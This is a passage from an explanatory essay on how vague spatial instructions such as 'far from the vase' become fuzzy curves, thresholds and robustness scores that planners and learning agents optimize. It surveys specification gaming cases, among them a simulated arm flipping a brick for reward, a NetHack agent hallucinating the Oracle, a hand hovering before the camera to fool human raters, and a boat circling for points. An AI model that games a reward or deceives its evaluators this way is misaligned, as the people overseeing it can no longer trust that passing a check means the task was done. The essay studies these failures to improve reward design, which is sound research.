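Engineers went on to use fuzzy control in many other machines, including the automatic trains that began running in Sendai, Japan, in 1987.

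### Why the curves did no harm

The steam-engine controller responded to whatever it measured and never searched for a state in which "positive big" had a convenient degree of truth. The pressure depended on the fire, the water and the controller's last few actions. If a curve was slightly wrong, the heat changed by slightly too much or too little, and the controller could correct the error after the next measurement, ten seconds later. Assilian advised changing the rules and leaving the curves alone, because the results depended little on the exact shape of any one curve.

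The robot's two speed rules are just as harmless until a planner uses them to find the quickest way to the door. Driving straight over the vase would take about 24 seconds, most of it at very low speed. Passing the vase with a clearance of 2 m makes the path 81 cm longer, but the robot can drive at 1 m/s throughout and arrive in 10.8 seconds. Passing any closer would lose more time to slower driving than the shorter path would save, and passing wider would only add distance. The quickest path therefore has a clearance of exactly 2 m, where the curve for "near" reaches zero. The owner would probably like this result, but it depends on a corner in the curve that the designer drew to control speed, without considering routes.

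### Maximizing "far from the vase"

Designers can also put the degree directly into the objective. Suppose the planner maximizes

score = w × (degree of "far from the vase") − path length in metres,

where the degree depends on the path's clearance. The weight, w, is the number of metres of extra driving that the designer would accept to turn a path that is wholly near the vase into one that is wholly far from it.

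Between 0.5 and 2 m, each extra metre of clearance raises the degree by 1/1.5, which adds 2w/3 to the score. It also lengthens the path at a rate of 2 arcsin(d/5), as before. The gain and the cost balance at a clearance of

d = 5 sin(w/3).

At a weight of 1, this gives 1.64 m. But the planner must also compare this path with the straight line through the vase, which has degree 0 and length 10 m and so scores −10. The best detour scores −w/3 − 10 cos(w/3), where w is the weight. At a weight of 0.5 this is −10.03, so the planner chooses the straight path. It chooses the detour only when the weight is above about 0.60.

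| Weight w | Clearance of best path | Degree of "far" | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 m |
| 0.61 | 1.01 m | 0.34 | 10.20 m |
| 0.8 | 1.32 m | 0.55 | 10.35 m |
| 1.0 | 1.64 m | 0.76 | 10.54 m |
| 1.5 | 2.00 m | 1.00 | 10.81 m |

The planner used to pass the vase at 50 cm every time, but now it drives into the vase whenever the weight is too low. The curve is flat below 0.5 m, where everything is near to degree 1, so a collision and a pass at 40 cm get the same nearness score. A small swerve therefore lengthens the path without lowering the degree of nearness. As the weight rises past 0.60, the best clearance jumps from zero to about 1 m, and no weight produces a clearance in between, such as 70 cm. From a weight of about 1.23 upwards, the robot stays at 2 m, because the curve is flat again beyond that point. The designer has replaced one arbitrary number with three: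 the two corners of the curve and the weight.

These numbers also interact in ways that are easy to get wrong. Suppose the designer extends "near" by moving its outer corner from 2 m to 2.2 m. Under the speed rules, the robot becomes more cautious, and its speed at a distance of 1.1 m drops from 0.46 to 0.42 m/s. But a planner with a weight of 1 now passes closer to the vase, at 1.45 m instead of 1.64 m, because the wider curve is less steep and each centimetre of detour reduces the degree of "near" by less. With a weight of 3, the same change moves the path outwards, from 2 m to 2.2 m.

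Rounding off the curve's corners would not remove the problem, since the clearance would still depend on the weight and on the curve's slope at each distance. Restoring the pass-or-fail test helps more. If the planner must keep at least 50 cm away and also maximizes the graded score, it passes at 50 cm for weights up to about 0.30. Above that, the clearance grows smoothly, reaching 83 cm at a weight of 0.5, with no collision.

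### The curve as an unknown threshold

The same curve also describes a designer who believes in a sharp threshold but doesn't know where it is. Suppose "far from the vase" starts at some exact distance, and the designer thinks that every distance from 0.5 to 2 m is equally likely. The probability that a path with clearance d has reached the threshold is then

(d − 0.5) / 1.5,

which is exactly the degree of "far". At 1.1 m, both are 0.4. Maximizing the graded score therefore gives the same path as maximizing the expected benefit to an owner who gains w if the robot clears her threshold and nothing otherwise.

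On this reading, the best path at a weight of 1 has a 76% chance of being far enough away. The owner has only one threshold, so if 1.64 m falls short of it, the robot comes too close on every trip, rather than on about one trip in four. If many people own such robots and their thresholds are spread evenly over the range, about a quarter of them will always be dissatisfied. Thresholds that cluster around an average would give an S-shaped curve like the one for "tall".

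Zadeh would not accept this probabilistic account of degrees, since he describes fuzzy sets as "completely nonstatistical in nature". The two readings differ over contradictions. If "and" takes the lower degree of its two parts, "near and not near" is half true at 1.25 m, but the probability that 1.25 m is on both sides of one threshold is zero. Asking the owner might also reveal an unknown threshold, but it need not settle a borderline case. With a single condition and a fixed curve, however, the planner receives the same numbers under either reading and chooses the same path. Treating "far" as a matter of degree then protects the owner from an optimizer no better than admitting that nobody knows the threshold.

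### Joining several conditions

Most instructions contain more than one condition, so the designer also has to decide how to combine their degrees. Suppose a lamp stands 2.2 m from the vase, the robot must drive between them, and the owner wants it to keep away from both. Leaving path length aside, and using the same curve for both objects, three possible crossing points score as follows:

| From vase | From lamp | Degrees of "far" | Minimum | Product | Sum |
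|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | 1.1 m | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 m | 0.7 m | 0.67 and 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 m | 0.2 m | 1.00 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The minimum and the product send the robot down the middle. The sum sends it past the lamp at 20 cm, and a path straight through the lamp would get the same score. Once the lamp's degree reaches zero, moving closer to the lamp doesn't lower the score, while the vase's degree can still rise. With ten objects in the room, knocking one over would lower the score by at most a tenth of the maximum.

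The minimum has a different weakness: it lets the optimizer reduce every other degree to the level of the lowest one without penalty. Zadeh compares it to sieves placed one after another, where the finest mesh determines what gets through. If a narrow passage limits the vase's degree to 0.4, the planner can let the lamp's degree fall from 1 to 0.4 without lowering the overall degree. It will do so when that shortens the path, as it usually does.

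The product depends on every condition, but a higher degree on one can make up for a lower degree on another. Suppose the owner asked the robot to keep away from the vase and to go slowly, and a path satisfies each request to degree 0.4. The product is 0.16. A faster path that stays farther from the vase might score 0.9 for distance and 0.2 for slowness. Its product is 0.18, so the optimizer prefers it. The optimizer can halve one degree whenever it more than doubles another. It will never choose a path with a degree of zero if some other path keeps every degree above zero.

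Interpreting degrees of truth as uncertainty about a threshold helps a designer choose between these rules. If the same unknown threshold for "far" applies to both objects, the probability that the robot is far from both is the minimum of the two degrees. If each object has its own threshold and the two are independent, the probability is the product of the degrees. The sum is the expected number of conditions that the path satisfies, so maximizing it allows staying far from the vase to make up for hitting the lamp.

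### "As close as possible to"

Some engineers write vague phrases into a specification on purpose. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2009) proposes a language for stating what a system must do when conditions may prevent it from doing everything. In the paper's example, an office computer must synchronize Alice's devices when she arrives and every 30 minutes afterwards. A network fault could make that impossible, so the engineer relaxes the requirement to "as early as possible" after she arrives and "as close as possible to" every 30 minutes after that.

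Fuzzy logic gives these phrases an exact meaning. For "as close as possible to" a quantity, the membership function is 1 at the ideal value and falls continuously on either side, but the definition does not specify how steeply. When two relaxed requirements conflict, the steepness of their curves can determine which one is met less fully, as it did with the robot's clearance. Whittle and colleagues treat fuzziness and probability as distinct, but they choose fuzzy logic partly because it can express uncertainty about where a threshold lies.

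They tried the language on a written plan for a smart home whose resident, Mary, is 65 and has to drink enough. The relaxed requirement asks the system to keep "as close as possible to" a minimum intake of liquid, and to reach the minimum eventually. Under the definition, the curve falls on both sides of the ideal, so by the first half of this requirement, a day on which Mary drinks more than the minimum scores lower than a day on which she drinks exactly the minimum. An optimizer that followed it literally would discourage her from drinking more once she had reached the minimum. In ordinary English, being close to a minimum is not as good as reaching it, and anything above it is fine. The phrase works better for her diet plan, which should come as close as possible to an ideal number of calories.

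The language has two features that would help with the vase. First, the engineer asks whether each requirement must always hold and, if so, does not relax it. For the robot, "do not hit the vase" would always hold, and only the extra clearance around the vase would be flexible. Second, the engineer separately records what matters, what the sensors measure, and how the two are related. Sensors in Mary's cups track how much she drinks, but she sometimes uses the cups to water the flowers. A system that counted only the water leaving the cups could record a healthy intake even if she gave most of the water to the flowers.

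### Scoring how safely a path passes

Another way to turn a pass/fail test into a matter of degree is to keep its threshold and measure how far a path is from it. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on measurements that change over time, such as "the distance to the vase is always at least 0.5 m" or "the robot is eventually within 1 m of the door". A path either satisfies such a formula or doesn't. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) presents a way to measure by how much the path satisfies or violates it.

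Fainekos and Pappas compare two signals under the rule that whenever a signal's value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two units of time. Both satisfy the rule, but one does so by such a small margin that a little random noise makes it fail. They define a signal's robustness as the largest disturbance it can tolerate without a change in whether it satisfies the rule. Their method for computing robustness never overstates it.

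Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, set out the calculation in a few rules. A condition such as "distance − 0.5 ≥ 0" scores whatever the left-hand side comes to. "And" takes the minimum of two scores, "always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum over time. For the vase, the score is therefore

robustness = clearance − 0.5.

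The score is positive when a path meets the requirement with some margin and negative when it fails. A path at 1.1 m scores 0.6, and a path at 0.3 m scores −0.2.

Robustness can also guarantee clearance between sensor reports. A robot that moves at 0.8 m per second and reports once a second is never more than 40 cm from its nearest reported position. If the clearance is at least 90 cm in every report, the true clearance must be at least 50 cm at all times. Fainekos and Pappas derive general conditions under which checking separate samples guarantees a property of the whole signal.

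An optimizer behaves differently with this score than with a degree of truth, because the score has no flat parts. Suppose the planner maximizes w times the robustness minus the path length. The best clearance is then 5 sin(w/2) metres, which rises smoothly from zero as the weight increases. Changing the threshold from 50 to 60 cm has no effect, because it subtracts the same constant from every path's score and so doesn't change which path is best. At a weight of 0.5 the robot passes at 1.24 m, and at weights of about 1.05 and above it scrapes along the side wall.

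The constants matter again when there are two conditions. If the robot must also stay at least 30 cm from the wall, and the planner maximizes the lower of the two robustness scores, it passes 1.35 m from the vase and 1.15 m from the wall. The 20 cm difference between the thresholds moves it 10 cm off the middle. If the formula also includes a speed limit, the minimum compares metres with metres per second, and switching to centimetres would change the best path unless the designer rescaled the speed too. Donzé and Maler write that the constants in such formulas are "often a result of guessing and estimation".

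### What the score leaves out

The minimum and maximum each take their value from a single moment. Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must rise above zero at some point during an interval. The first stays positive for much of the interval, the second has one short spike, and the third rises only just before the interval ends. All three reach the same height, so they get the same score. Donzé and Maler therefore add a second measure of how far events can shift in time before the requirement switches between true and false.

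*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this weakness locality, and describes another, masking, in which the worst part of a formula hides all the others. Two robots that come within 60 cm of the vase get the same robustness even if one is that close for an instant and the other circles at that distance for ten minutes. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) also treats this as the main shortcoming of the usual score, and proposes one based on averages. Averages reward improvement everywhere, but a plain average would also bring back the trade between the vase and the lamp. An averaged score therefore needs a separate guarantee that a positive value means the path satisfies every condition.

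Researchers call this guarantee soundness, and a score can lose it for purely practical reasons. Many optimization methods work by following slopes, and the minimum and maximum have sharp corners where no slope exists. Programmers often replace them with smooth approximations. According to *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021), one common choice, known as log-sum-exp, is smooth but not sound. It replaces the maximum of several scores with

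(1/k) × ln(sum of e^(k × score)),

where a larger k gives a closer approximation.

An optimizer could exploit this. Suppose a robot has to come within 1 m of the door at least once, the sensor takes ten readings, and k is 10. If the robot is 1.1 m from the door at every reading, each one scores −0.1, so the true maximum is −0.1 and the robot has failed. The approximation gives (ln 10 − 1) / 10 = +0.13. A robot that is far away for nine readings and at 0.95 m for one has succeeded, but it scores only about 0.05. A planner maximizing the approximation would therefore keep the robot waiting just outside the 1 m limit, because the formula adds a contribution from every reading.

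*Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) describes a sound alternative. It replaces the maximum with a weighted average of the scores, which can never exceed the highest score, so waiting outside scores −0.1. It replaces the minimum with a version of log-sum-exp that can only underestimate it. This errs on the safe side, but the planner may reject a path that satisfies the condition. For example, if all ten readings put the robot 10 cm farther from the vase than the limit requires, the approximate minimum is −0.13 and the path is rejected. A larger k reduces both errors. *STLCG++* (2025) reports that in deep learning, programmers commonly raise k during the run so that the score is most accurate towards the end.

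Recent work uses robustness to train agents by reinforcement learning, but an agent's current position doesn't determine how much robustness it can still achieve. An agent 1 m from the vase may have kept its distance all along, or it may have passed the vase at 20 cm, in which case its robustness can no longer rise above −0.3. The agent therefore needs some memory of its path, and for long or nested conditions the number of histories to distinguish becomes unmanageable. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, translate the formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records what the agent still has to do, and base the reward on that state. Their agents satisfied the formulas more often, and with higher robustness, than agents trained on earlier robustness rewards. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic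 Specifications* (2026) instead bases the reward on a tube, a region around the permitted paths that changes over time. Both methods make an agent better at satisfying a formula whose distances somebody has already chosen.

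## Recorded cases in simulated robots and games

Designers have to decide what to measure before they can choose a distance, and many recorded failures began with that decision. Krakovna has kept a public list of specification gaming cases since 2018, and it had about 60 entries by 2020. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, names the original sources. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, 16 of them newly recounted by the researchers involved. Most of the cases involving distance or contact date from 2024 or earlier.

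### Which point the test measures

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Agents rewarded only for a finished stack learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added smaller rewards for progress, a technique known as reward shaping.

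| Word | Written test | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

Popov and colleagues note that the brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it, but this depends on which point of the brick the program measures. The arm mentioned earlier turned its brick over during the development of these rewards, when the program measured the wrong point. In a DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which is a brick's height above the table when the brick is upside down.

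The post makes it sound as if a higher face earned a higher reward. A reader asked why the agent didn't then put the upturned brick on top of the other one. A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so stacking the bricks would not have increased it.

Flipping the brick was probably not the highest-scoring behaviour either. With the rewards in the table, an agent that flipped the brick after one second would collect 0.25 on each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. An agent that finished the stack after five seconds would collect 50 from the last 50 steps alone. Unlike the route planner, this agent had probably found an easy reward and stopped improving.

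Popov and colleagues also found that these rewards led some agents to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. Others never stacked it, because they would have lost the grasping reward before they began to earn the stacking reward. After the researchers addressed these problems, their trained agents stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

A score can also measure the wrong part of a body. Krcah (2008) evolved virtual creatures to jump, using a program that repeatedly kept and varied the highest scorers. According to the list, the score was the height of the block that had been closest to the ground at the start. Jumping raises this block, but so does turning upside down. The creatures evolved into long vertical poles and flipped over, and a longer pole would lift the block higher. If the score had used whichever block was lowest at each moment, flipping over would have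 earned little or nothing. The list cites *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a fact-checked collection by Lehman and colleagues, as the source for this case.

### Getting closer and making contact

A reward for approaching something can fail even if the program measures the distance correctly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point.

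Suppose the agent receives a reward proportional to how much closer the bicycle gets to the goal, and no penalty for moving away. If the bicycle rides in a circle of radius 50 m around the start, it gets 100 m closer to the goal during half of each lap and 100 m farther away during the other half. If the goal is 1 km away, ten laps earn as much reward as riding all the way there, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

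In the list, the bicycle circles the goal instead of the starting point. This can't be right if the reward was for getting closer, because a bicycle circling at a constant distance never gets closer. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, gives another version, in which the extra reward was for balancing and the agent circled because turning towards the goal risked a fall. That would be a different mistake, and fixing it would require a different change.

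Rewarding contact can produce the same kind of loop. Parr and the list both describe a soccer robot whose designers wanted it to score goals and added a reward for touching the ball. They mistakenly rewarded every touch, so the robot went to the ball and vibrated against it, collecting the reward repeatedly without trying to score.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Dharna and colleagues recount that it scored 20% more than human players on average, even though it caught fire and never finished the race.

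### Potential-based shaping

A reward for progress is safe from such loops if going back costs exactly what coming forward earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. The designer gives every state a number called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a step from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

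F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ is the potential, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Klassen illustrates the problem with an agent that moves along four positions in a row. Each step left or right gives a reward of −1, and moving on to the goal from the last position gives 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 to the reward for each step right. A step right then gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so stepping right and back again gives a net reward of 1. The agent can therefore always increase its total reward by doing this once more before going to the goal.

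Klassen then gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. With no discounting, a step right still earns an extra 3, but a step left now loses an extra 3. Stepping right and then back loses 2 in total, as it did without the bonus. Going straight to the goal earns 106 instead of the original 97, and the difference of 9 is the goal's potential minus that of the starting position.

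The same cancellation happens on any route. Over n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state),

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as the steps continue. If γ is exactly 1, the theorem assumes that every way of behaving eventually reaches the same end state, so the first term is the same for all of them. Either way, the extra reward changes the total of every policy, or way of behaving, by the same amount from a given start. The best policy remains the best, and a policy that was nearly as good remains nearly as good.

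If the bicycle's potential were minus its distance to the goal, with no discounting, it would gain 100 on the half of the 50 m-radius circle where it approaches the goal and lose 100 on the half where it moves away. If the soccer robot's potential were higher while it touched the ball, it would gain a reward on making contact and lose the same amount on breaking it, so vibrating against the ball would earn nothing.

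Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to know more about that task to be sure.

### What the theorem leaves unsolved

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies of the original reward, so it also preserves that reward's faults. If the owner's "close to the door" has become "within 1 m of the door", shaping can help the robot learn to get there, but the robot still has no reason to go closer.

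Potential-based shaping also cannot make a robot keep away from something. Suppose the designer gives every position within 1 m of the vase a potential of −5 and every other position a potential of 0. With no discounting, the robot loses 5 on entering this region and gets 5 back on leaving it. A path straight through the vase therefore gets the same total shaping reward as a path around it. To change the best path, a penalty for passing near the vase has to be part of the original reward, and the designer still has to choose its size.

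The designer also has to find a useful potential. In a grid test, Ng and colleagues divided the number of steps to the goal by 0.8 and made the result negative, because an attempted move worked at least 80% of the time. The ideal potential would be the highest total reward obtainable from each state, but finding it would nearly solve the task. Parr warns that a bad potential can waste exploration and slow learning, although the best policy stays the same.

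Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that uses the potential as its initial estimate of how good each state is, so the potential can be seen as a first guess that training can correct.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based reward shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on the scale of the added rewards.

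For the Lego arm, the theorem might have helped less than it seems, because stacking was probably the best policy already. A guarantee about the best policy would not by itself have stopped the agent from learning a worse one. A potential would at least have ended the steady reward for an upturned brick. Popov and colleagues instead started each attempt partway through a successful one, using a controller that could already do the task. The agents then learned to stack with a reward for finished stacks only and no written test for "reach" or "grasp".

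### Which object moves, and which object counts

The distance between two objects can shrink when something underneath them moves. In a case the list attributes to Chopra (2018), who reported it as an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, a robot arm had to slide a block to a target position on a table. It moved the table instead, which brought the block to the target.

The designer presumably assumed the table would stay still. "Slide the block to the target" doesn't include that condition, and few people would think to add it. A tighter threshold on the final distance would not have helped, because the agent could still meet it by moving the table. The designer could have fixed the table in place or measured the block's movement relative to it.

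In the computer game NetHack, an agent passed a proximity test by standing next to something other than its target. The player explores a dungeon, and one benchmark task is to reach a character called the Oracle, somewhere on levels 4 to 9. The program counted the task as done when the Oracle's symbol was next to the player. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that achieved this in 40% of its attempts, an unprecedented rate. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations. While the character hallucinates, every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random, so eventually one beside the player looked like the Oracle and the program counted the task as done.

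"Next to" had an exact and uncontroversial meaning here, as "above" did for Bahdanau and colleagues' blocks. The exploit was possible because the program checked what the screen displayed instead of which character was there. Earlier agents had not found it, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because a language model guided its exploration.

### Who looks, and where the sensors are

Having a person judge the result removes the need to write a test, but the person can judge only what they see. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents by repeatedly showing people two short clips and asking which came closer to the goal. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

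A camera image shows the horizontal and vertical positions of objects but gives only weak cues about their distance. From one viewpoint, a hand well in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. The paper equates 5,000 judgements with about five hours of work, or under four seconds each, so people had little time to look for the difference. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues for depth. Programs trained on images to recognise success can make similar mistakes.

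The best-known case involving sensors is only an anecdote. A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh described connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to teach it to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The list cites only the tweet, which gives no code, data or number of trials.

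The story is plausible and, if true, would be a clear example of failure. The owner wanted the Roomba to avoid furniture, but the reward counted only collisions at the front. Changing how hard a bump had to be to count would not have helped, because bumps at the back did not register.

A better-documented case involves a robot that Vamplew (2004) built from a Lego kit. It could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it earned a reward for staying on a track. Vamplew wanted it to follow the track around a curve. Instead, it alternated left and right turns to reverse along a straight section, where staying on the track was easier. The reward required the robot to stay on the track but not to make progress.

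### Faults in the simulator

Sometimes a test measures the right thing, but the simulator lets an agent pass it in a way the real world would not. Cheney and colleagues (2013) evolved soft-bodied creatures in a simulator that calculated movement in discrete time steps. Some creatures sank into the floor between steps, before the simulator detected the collision, and the force that pushed them back out gave them free energy. The robot that crossed the forbidden circle between position reports also exploited the time between checks.

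Le Paine and colleagues (2019) gave an agent the task of stacking two blocks so that one stayed in contact with a sensor on a wall. Because of a bug, the agent could press an object against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after contact ended.

It isn't always clear whether the fault lies in the simulator or the objective. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground that at first had no outer boundary. The hiders had a head start, so they grabbed a movable wall and ran away with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They clearly kept away from the seekers, but the researchers wanted them to build shelters and use the objects around them. The researchers added boundary walls to the simulator and a penalty for going outside to the objective. Dharna and colleagues remark that the case could go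 under either heading because the fix changed both.

### Thresholds that mattered

In a few cases, the threshold did decide the outcome. Whidden (2024) trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, the program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent left its starting room but then stayed in the first town, near some flowers and moving water, because the animation kept producing screens different enough to earn the reward. Raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more to count as new, made the agent move on.

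Whidden had to turn the vague phrase "looks like somewhere I have already been" into a number. The first threshold was plainly too low, since a player who has been looking at the same flowers for an hour is clearly not somewhere new. A threshold that was much too high would have withheld the reward for new places that resembled old ones.

The other case concerns a simulated humanoid that learns to walk. Programmers usually end an attempt when its torso drops below a certain height, their test for a fall. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed this test to see what their program would find. The program searched for as many different ways of moving as possible, including different proportions of time that each foot spent on the ground. The researchers had assumed that a proportion of zero was impossible. The humanoid fell over immediately and slid along on its hips, holding its torso and hands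 in the air, so its feet almost never touched the ground.

This was more a discovery than a case of gaming, since the researchers had asked for variety. It also shows that a threshold can work well even if its exact position is arbitrary. No particular torso height marks the point where a person has fallen over, yet the usual test had excluded this behaviour without trouble.

### How much vagueness explains

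If vagueness were to blame for a case, we would expect competent speakers to hesitate over whether the agent had done what the designer asked. We might also expect a different threshold to have prevented the behaviour. The main cases compare as follows, with the Roomba included on the assumption that the tweet is accurate:

| Case | What went wrong | Kind of fault | Would another threshold have helped? |
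|---|---|---|---|
| Lego brick | Height taken from the wrong point | Measurement | Yes, if higher than an upturned brick |
| Pole-vaulting | Score followed one block chosen at the start | Measurement | No |
| Bicycle | Riding away cost nothing | Measurement | No |
| Soccer robot | Every touch earned a reward | Measurement | No |
| Moving table | Nothing held the table still | Simulator or omission | No |
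| NetHack | Program checked appearance, not identity | Measurement | No |
| Hand and camera | People saw only one viewpoint | Measurement | No |
| Roomba | No sensors at the back | Measurement | No |
| Hide-and-seek | Playground had no boundary | Simulator or omission | No |
| Sinking into the floor | Collisions missed between time steps | Simulator | No |
| Pokémon | Small changes counted as a new screen | Threshold | Yes |

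None of these cases is borderline. An arm has clearly not grasped a brick that is lying upside down on the table, and a hand is clearly not holding something it isn't touching. A different threshold would have helped in some cases, but even there the original one accepted behaviour that was clearly wrong.

Vagueness may still have contributed at an earlier stage. "Grasp" and "explore" don't specify what to measure, so the designers had to choose a substitute, and some substitutes were bad. But exact relations need substitutes too, and the program checked the wrong thing even for a relation as precise as "the Oracle is in the next square".

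The record is also a poor place to look for borderline cases. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post in which Krakovna introduced the list, limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A robot that passes a vase at exactly 50 cm on every trip would not qualify, because its owner couldn't say whether it had disobeyed her. People are also less likely to write down such a dull case. So the list supports the claim that vagueness explains few of the spectacular failures, but we can't use it to estimate how often optimizers settle for a borderline result that nobody reports.

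## When the agent learns what "close by" means

In the cases so far, people chose the thresholds and curves before optimization began. A designer can instead let a system learn what a spatial relation means, from examples or from its own experience. A learned meaning may suit a particular room or game better than a general definition would. But if the training that improves the system's behaviour can also change that meaning, it may drift toward whichever definition earns more reward.

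Suppose training can adjust the robot's 50 cm threshold as well as its path, and only path length counts. The threshold then falls to zero and the robot drives through the vase. To resist this, the designer could add a penalty of c times the square of the threshold's departure from 50 cm, in metres. For small clearances the shortest path is about 10 + 0.2d² metres long, so the best threshold is

d = 0.5c / (c + 0.2).

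This gives 42 cm when c is 1, 25 cm when c is 0.2, and zero when there is no penalty. No matter how large c gets, the learned threshold stays a little below the designer's.

### Learning from examples of success

One way to avoid this drift is to learn the meaning from examples the agent can't influence. Bahdanau and colleagues trained some agents on their programmed definition of "above" and another with a method called AGILE, which never used that definition. In AGILE, a second neural network, the reward model, received instructions paired with pictures of the finished arrangement. It learned to distinguish these pairs from arrangements the agent had produced, and the agent earned a reward whenever the model gave more than a 50% probability that an arrangement was a finished one.

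The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time, almost as often as the best agent trained on the programmed reward. It needed more than 100,000 examples for its best results, and with 8,000 it reached only 60%. The examples all followed the designers' rule that "above" means directly above, so the model learned that arbitrary choice as part of the word's meaning.

AGILE has the opposite problem to drift. Its reward model is trained to treat everything the agent produces as a failure, including arrangements that satisfy the instruction. As the agent improves, more of these supposed failures are correct, so the model learns to reject correct arrangements and the agent gets worse. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the 75% of arrangements that the model scored highest and used only the rest as examples of failure. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance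 declined after 100 to 200 million steps.

Robots that learn from camera images can exploit a learned test more directly. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The reward came from a classifier, a network that estimates from an image the probability that the robot has done the task. A robot can find scenes that are unlike any of the classifier's training images and that the classifier wrongly scores as success. With an ordinary classifier, the robot failed every trial of all three tasks. This doesn't prove that it exploited such errors each time, because a classifier that gave no useful guidance would have led to the same result.

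Singh and colleagues had the robot ask a person about 25 to 75 scenes in each training run, choosing those that the classifier rated most likely to be successes. Combined with a method that, like AGILE, treats the robot's own scenes as failures, these queries raised the success rate to 100% on all three tasks, with ten trials each. Asking about the scenes on which the classifier was least certain worked less well, even though they probably include the borderline cases. A robot that maximizes the classifier's output heads for the scenes with the highest ratings, so mistakes there do the most damage.

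Designers can also keep the definition fixed while the agent learns everything else. Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, built an agent that sets its own goals for three blocks and rewards itself for reaching them. It can't change what "close" means, because a fixed program computes that from the straight-line distance between two blocks. "Far from" is the negation of "close", so an instruction to put the red block far from the green one succeeds as soon as the distance passes the threshold, even if only barely.

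### GRAIL: spatial words shaped by game reward

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses reward directly to shape the meaning of spatial words. Its agents play three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a child at the top of the screen. In Seaquest, the player rescues divers before the oxygen runs out, and in Skiing, the player steers downhill between pairs of flags. The agents follow rules such as "if the player is left of a ladder, go right".

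The same word needs a different meaning in each game. Being left of a ladder matters in Kangaroo only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest a diver can be at any depth, and in Skiing the player has to start steering before reaching the flags. Programmers previously wrote a separate function for each relation in each game. GRAIL replaces these with small neural networks that act as trainable membership functions. Each network takes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, as fractions of the screen's width and height, and returns the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the relation holds.

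Game reward alone doesn't tie a network to the word it is named after, and Shindo and colleagues warn that training could even swap "left" and "right". They therefore had a language model, either Claude or GPT-4o, write a short program for each relation that expressed its general meaning. During training, GRAIL compares each network with this program at 49 × 49 relative positions and adds a penalty for disagreement. Training minimizes

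game loss + c × (1 − γ × t/T) × disagreement.

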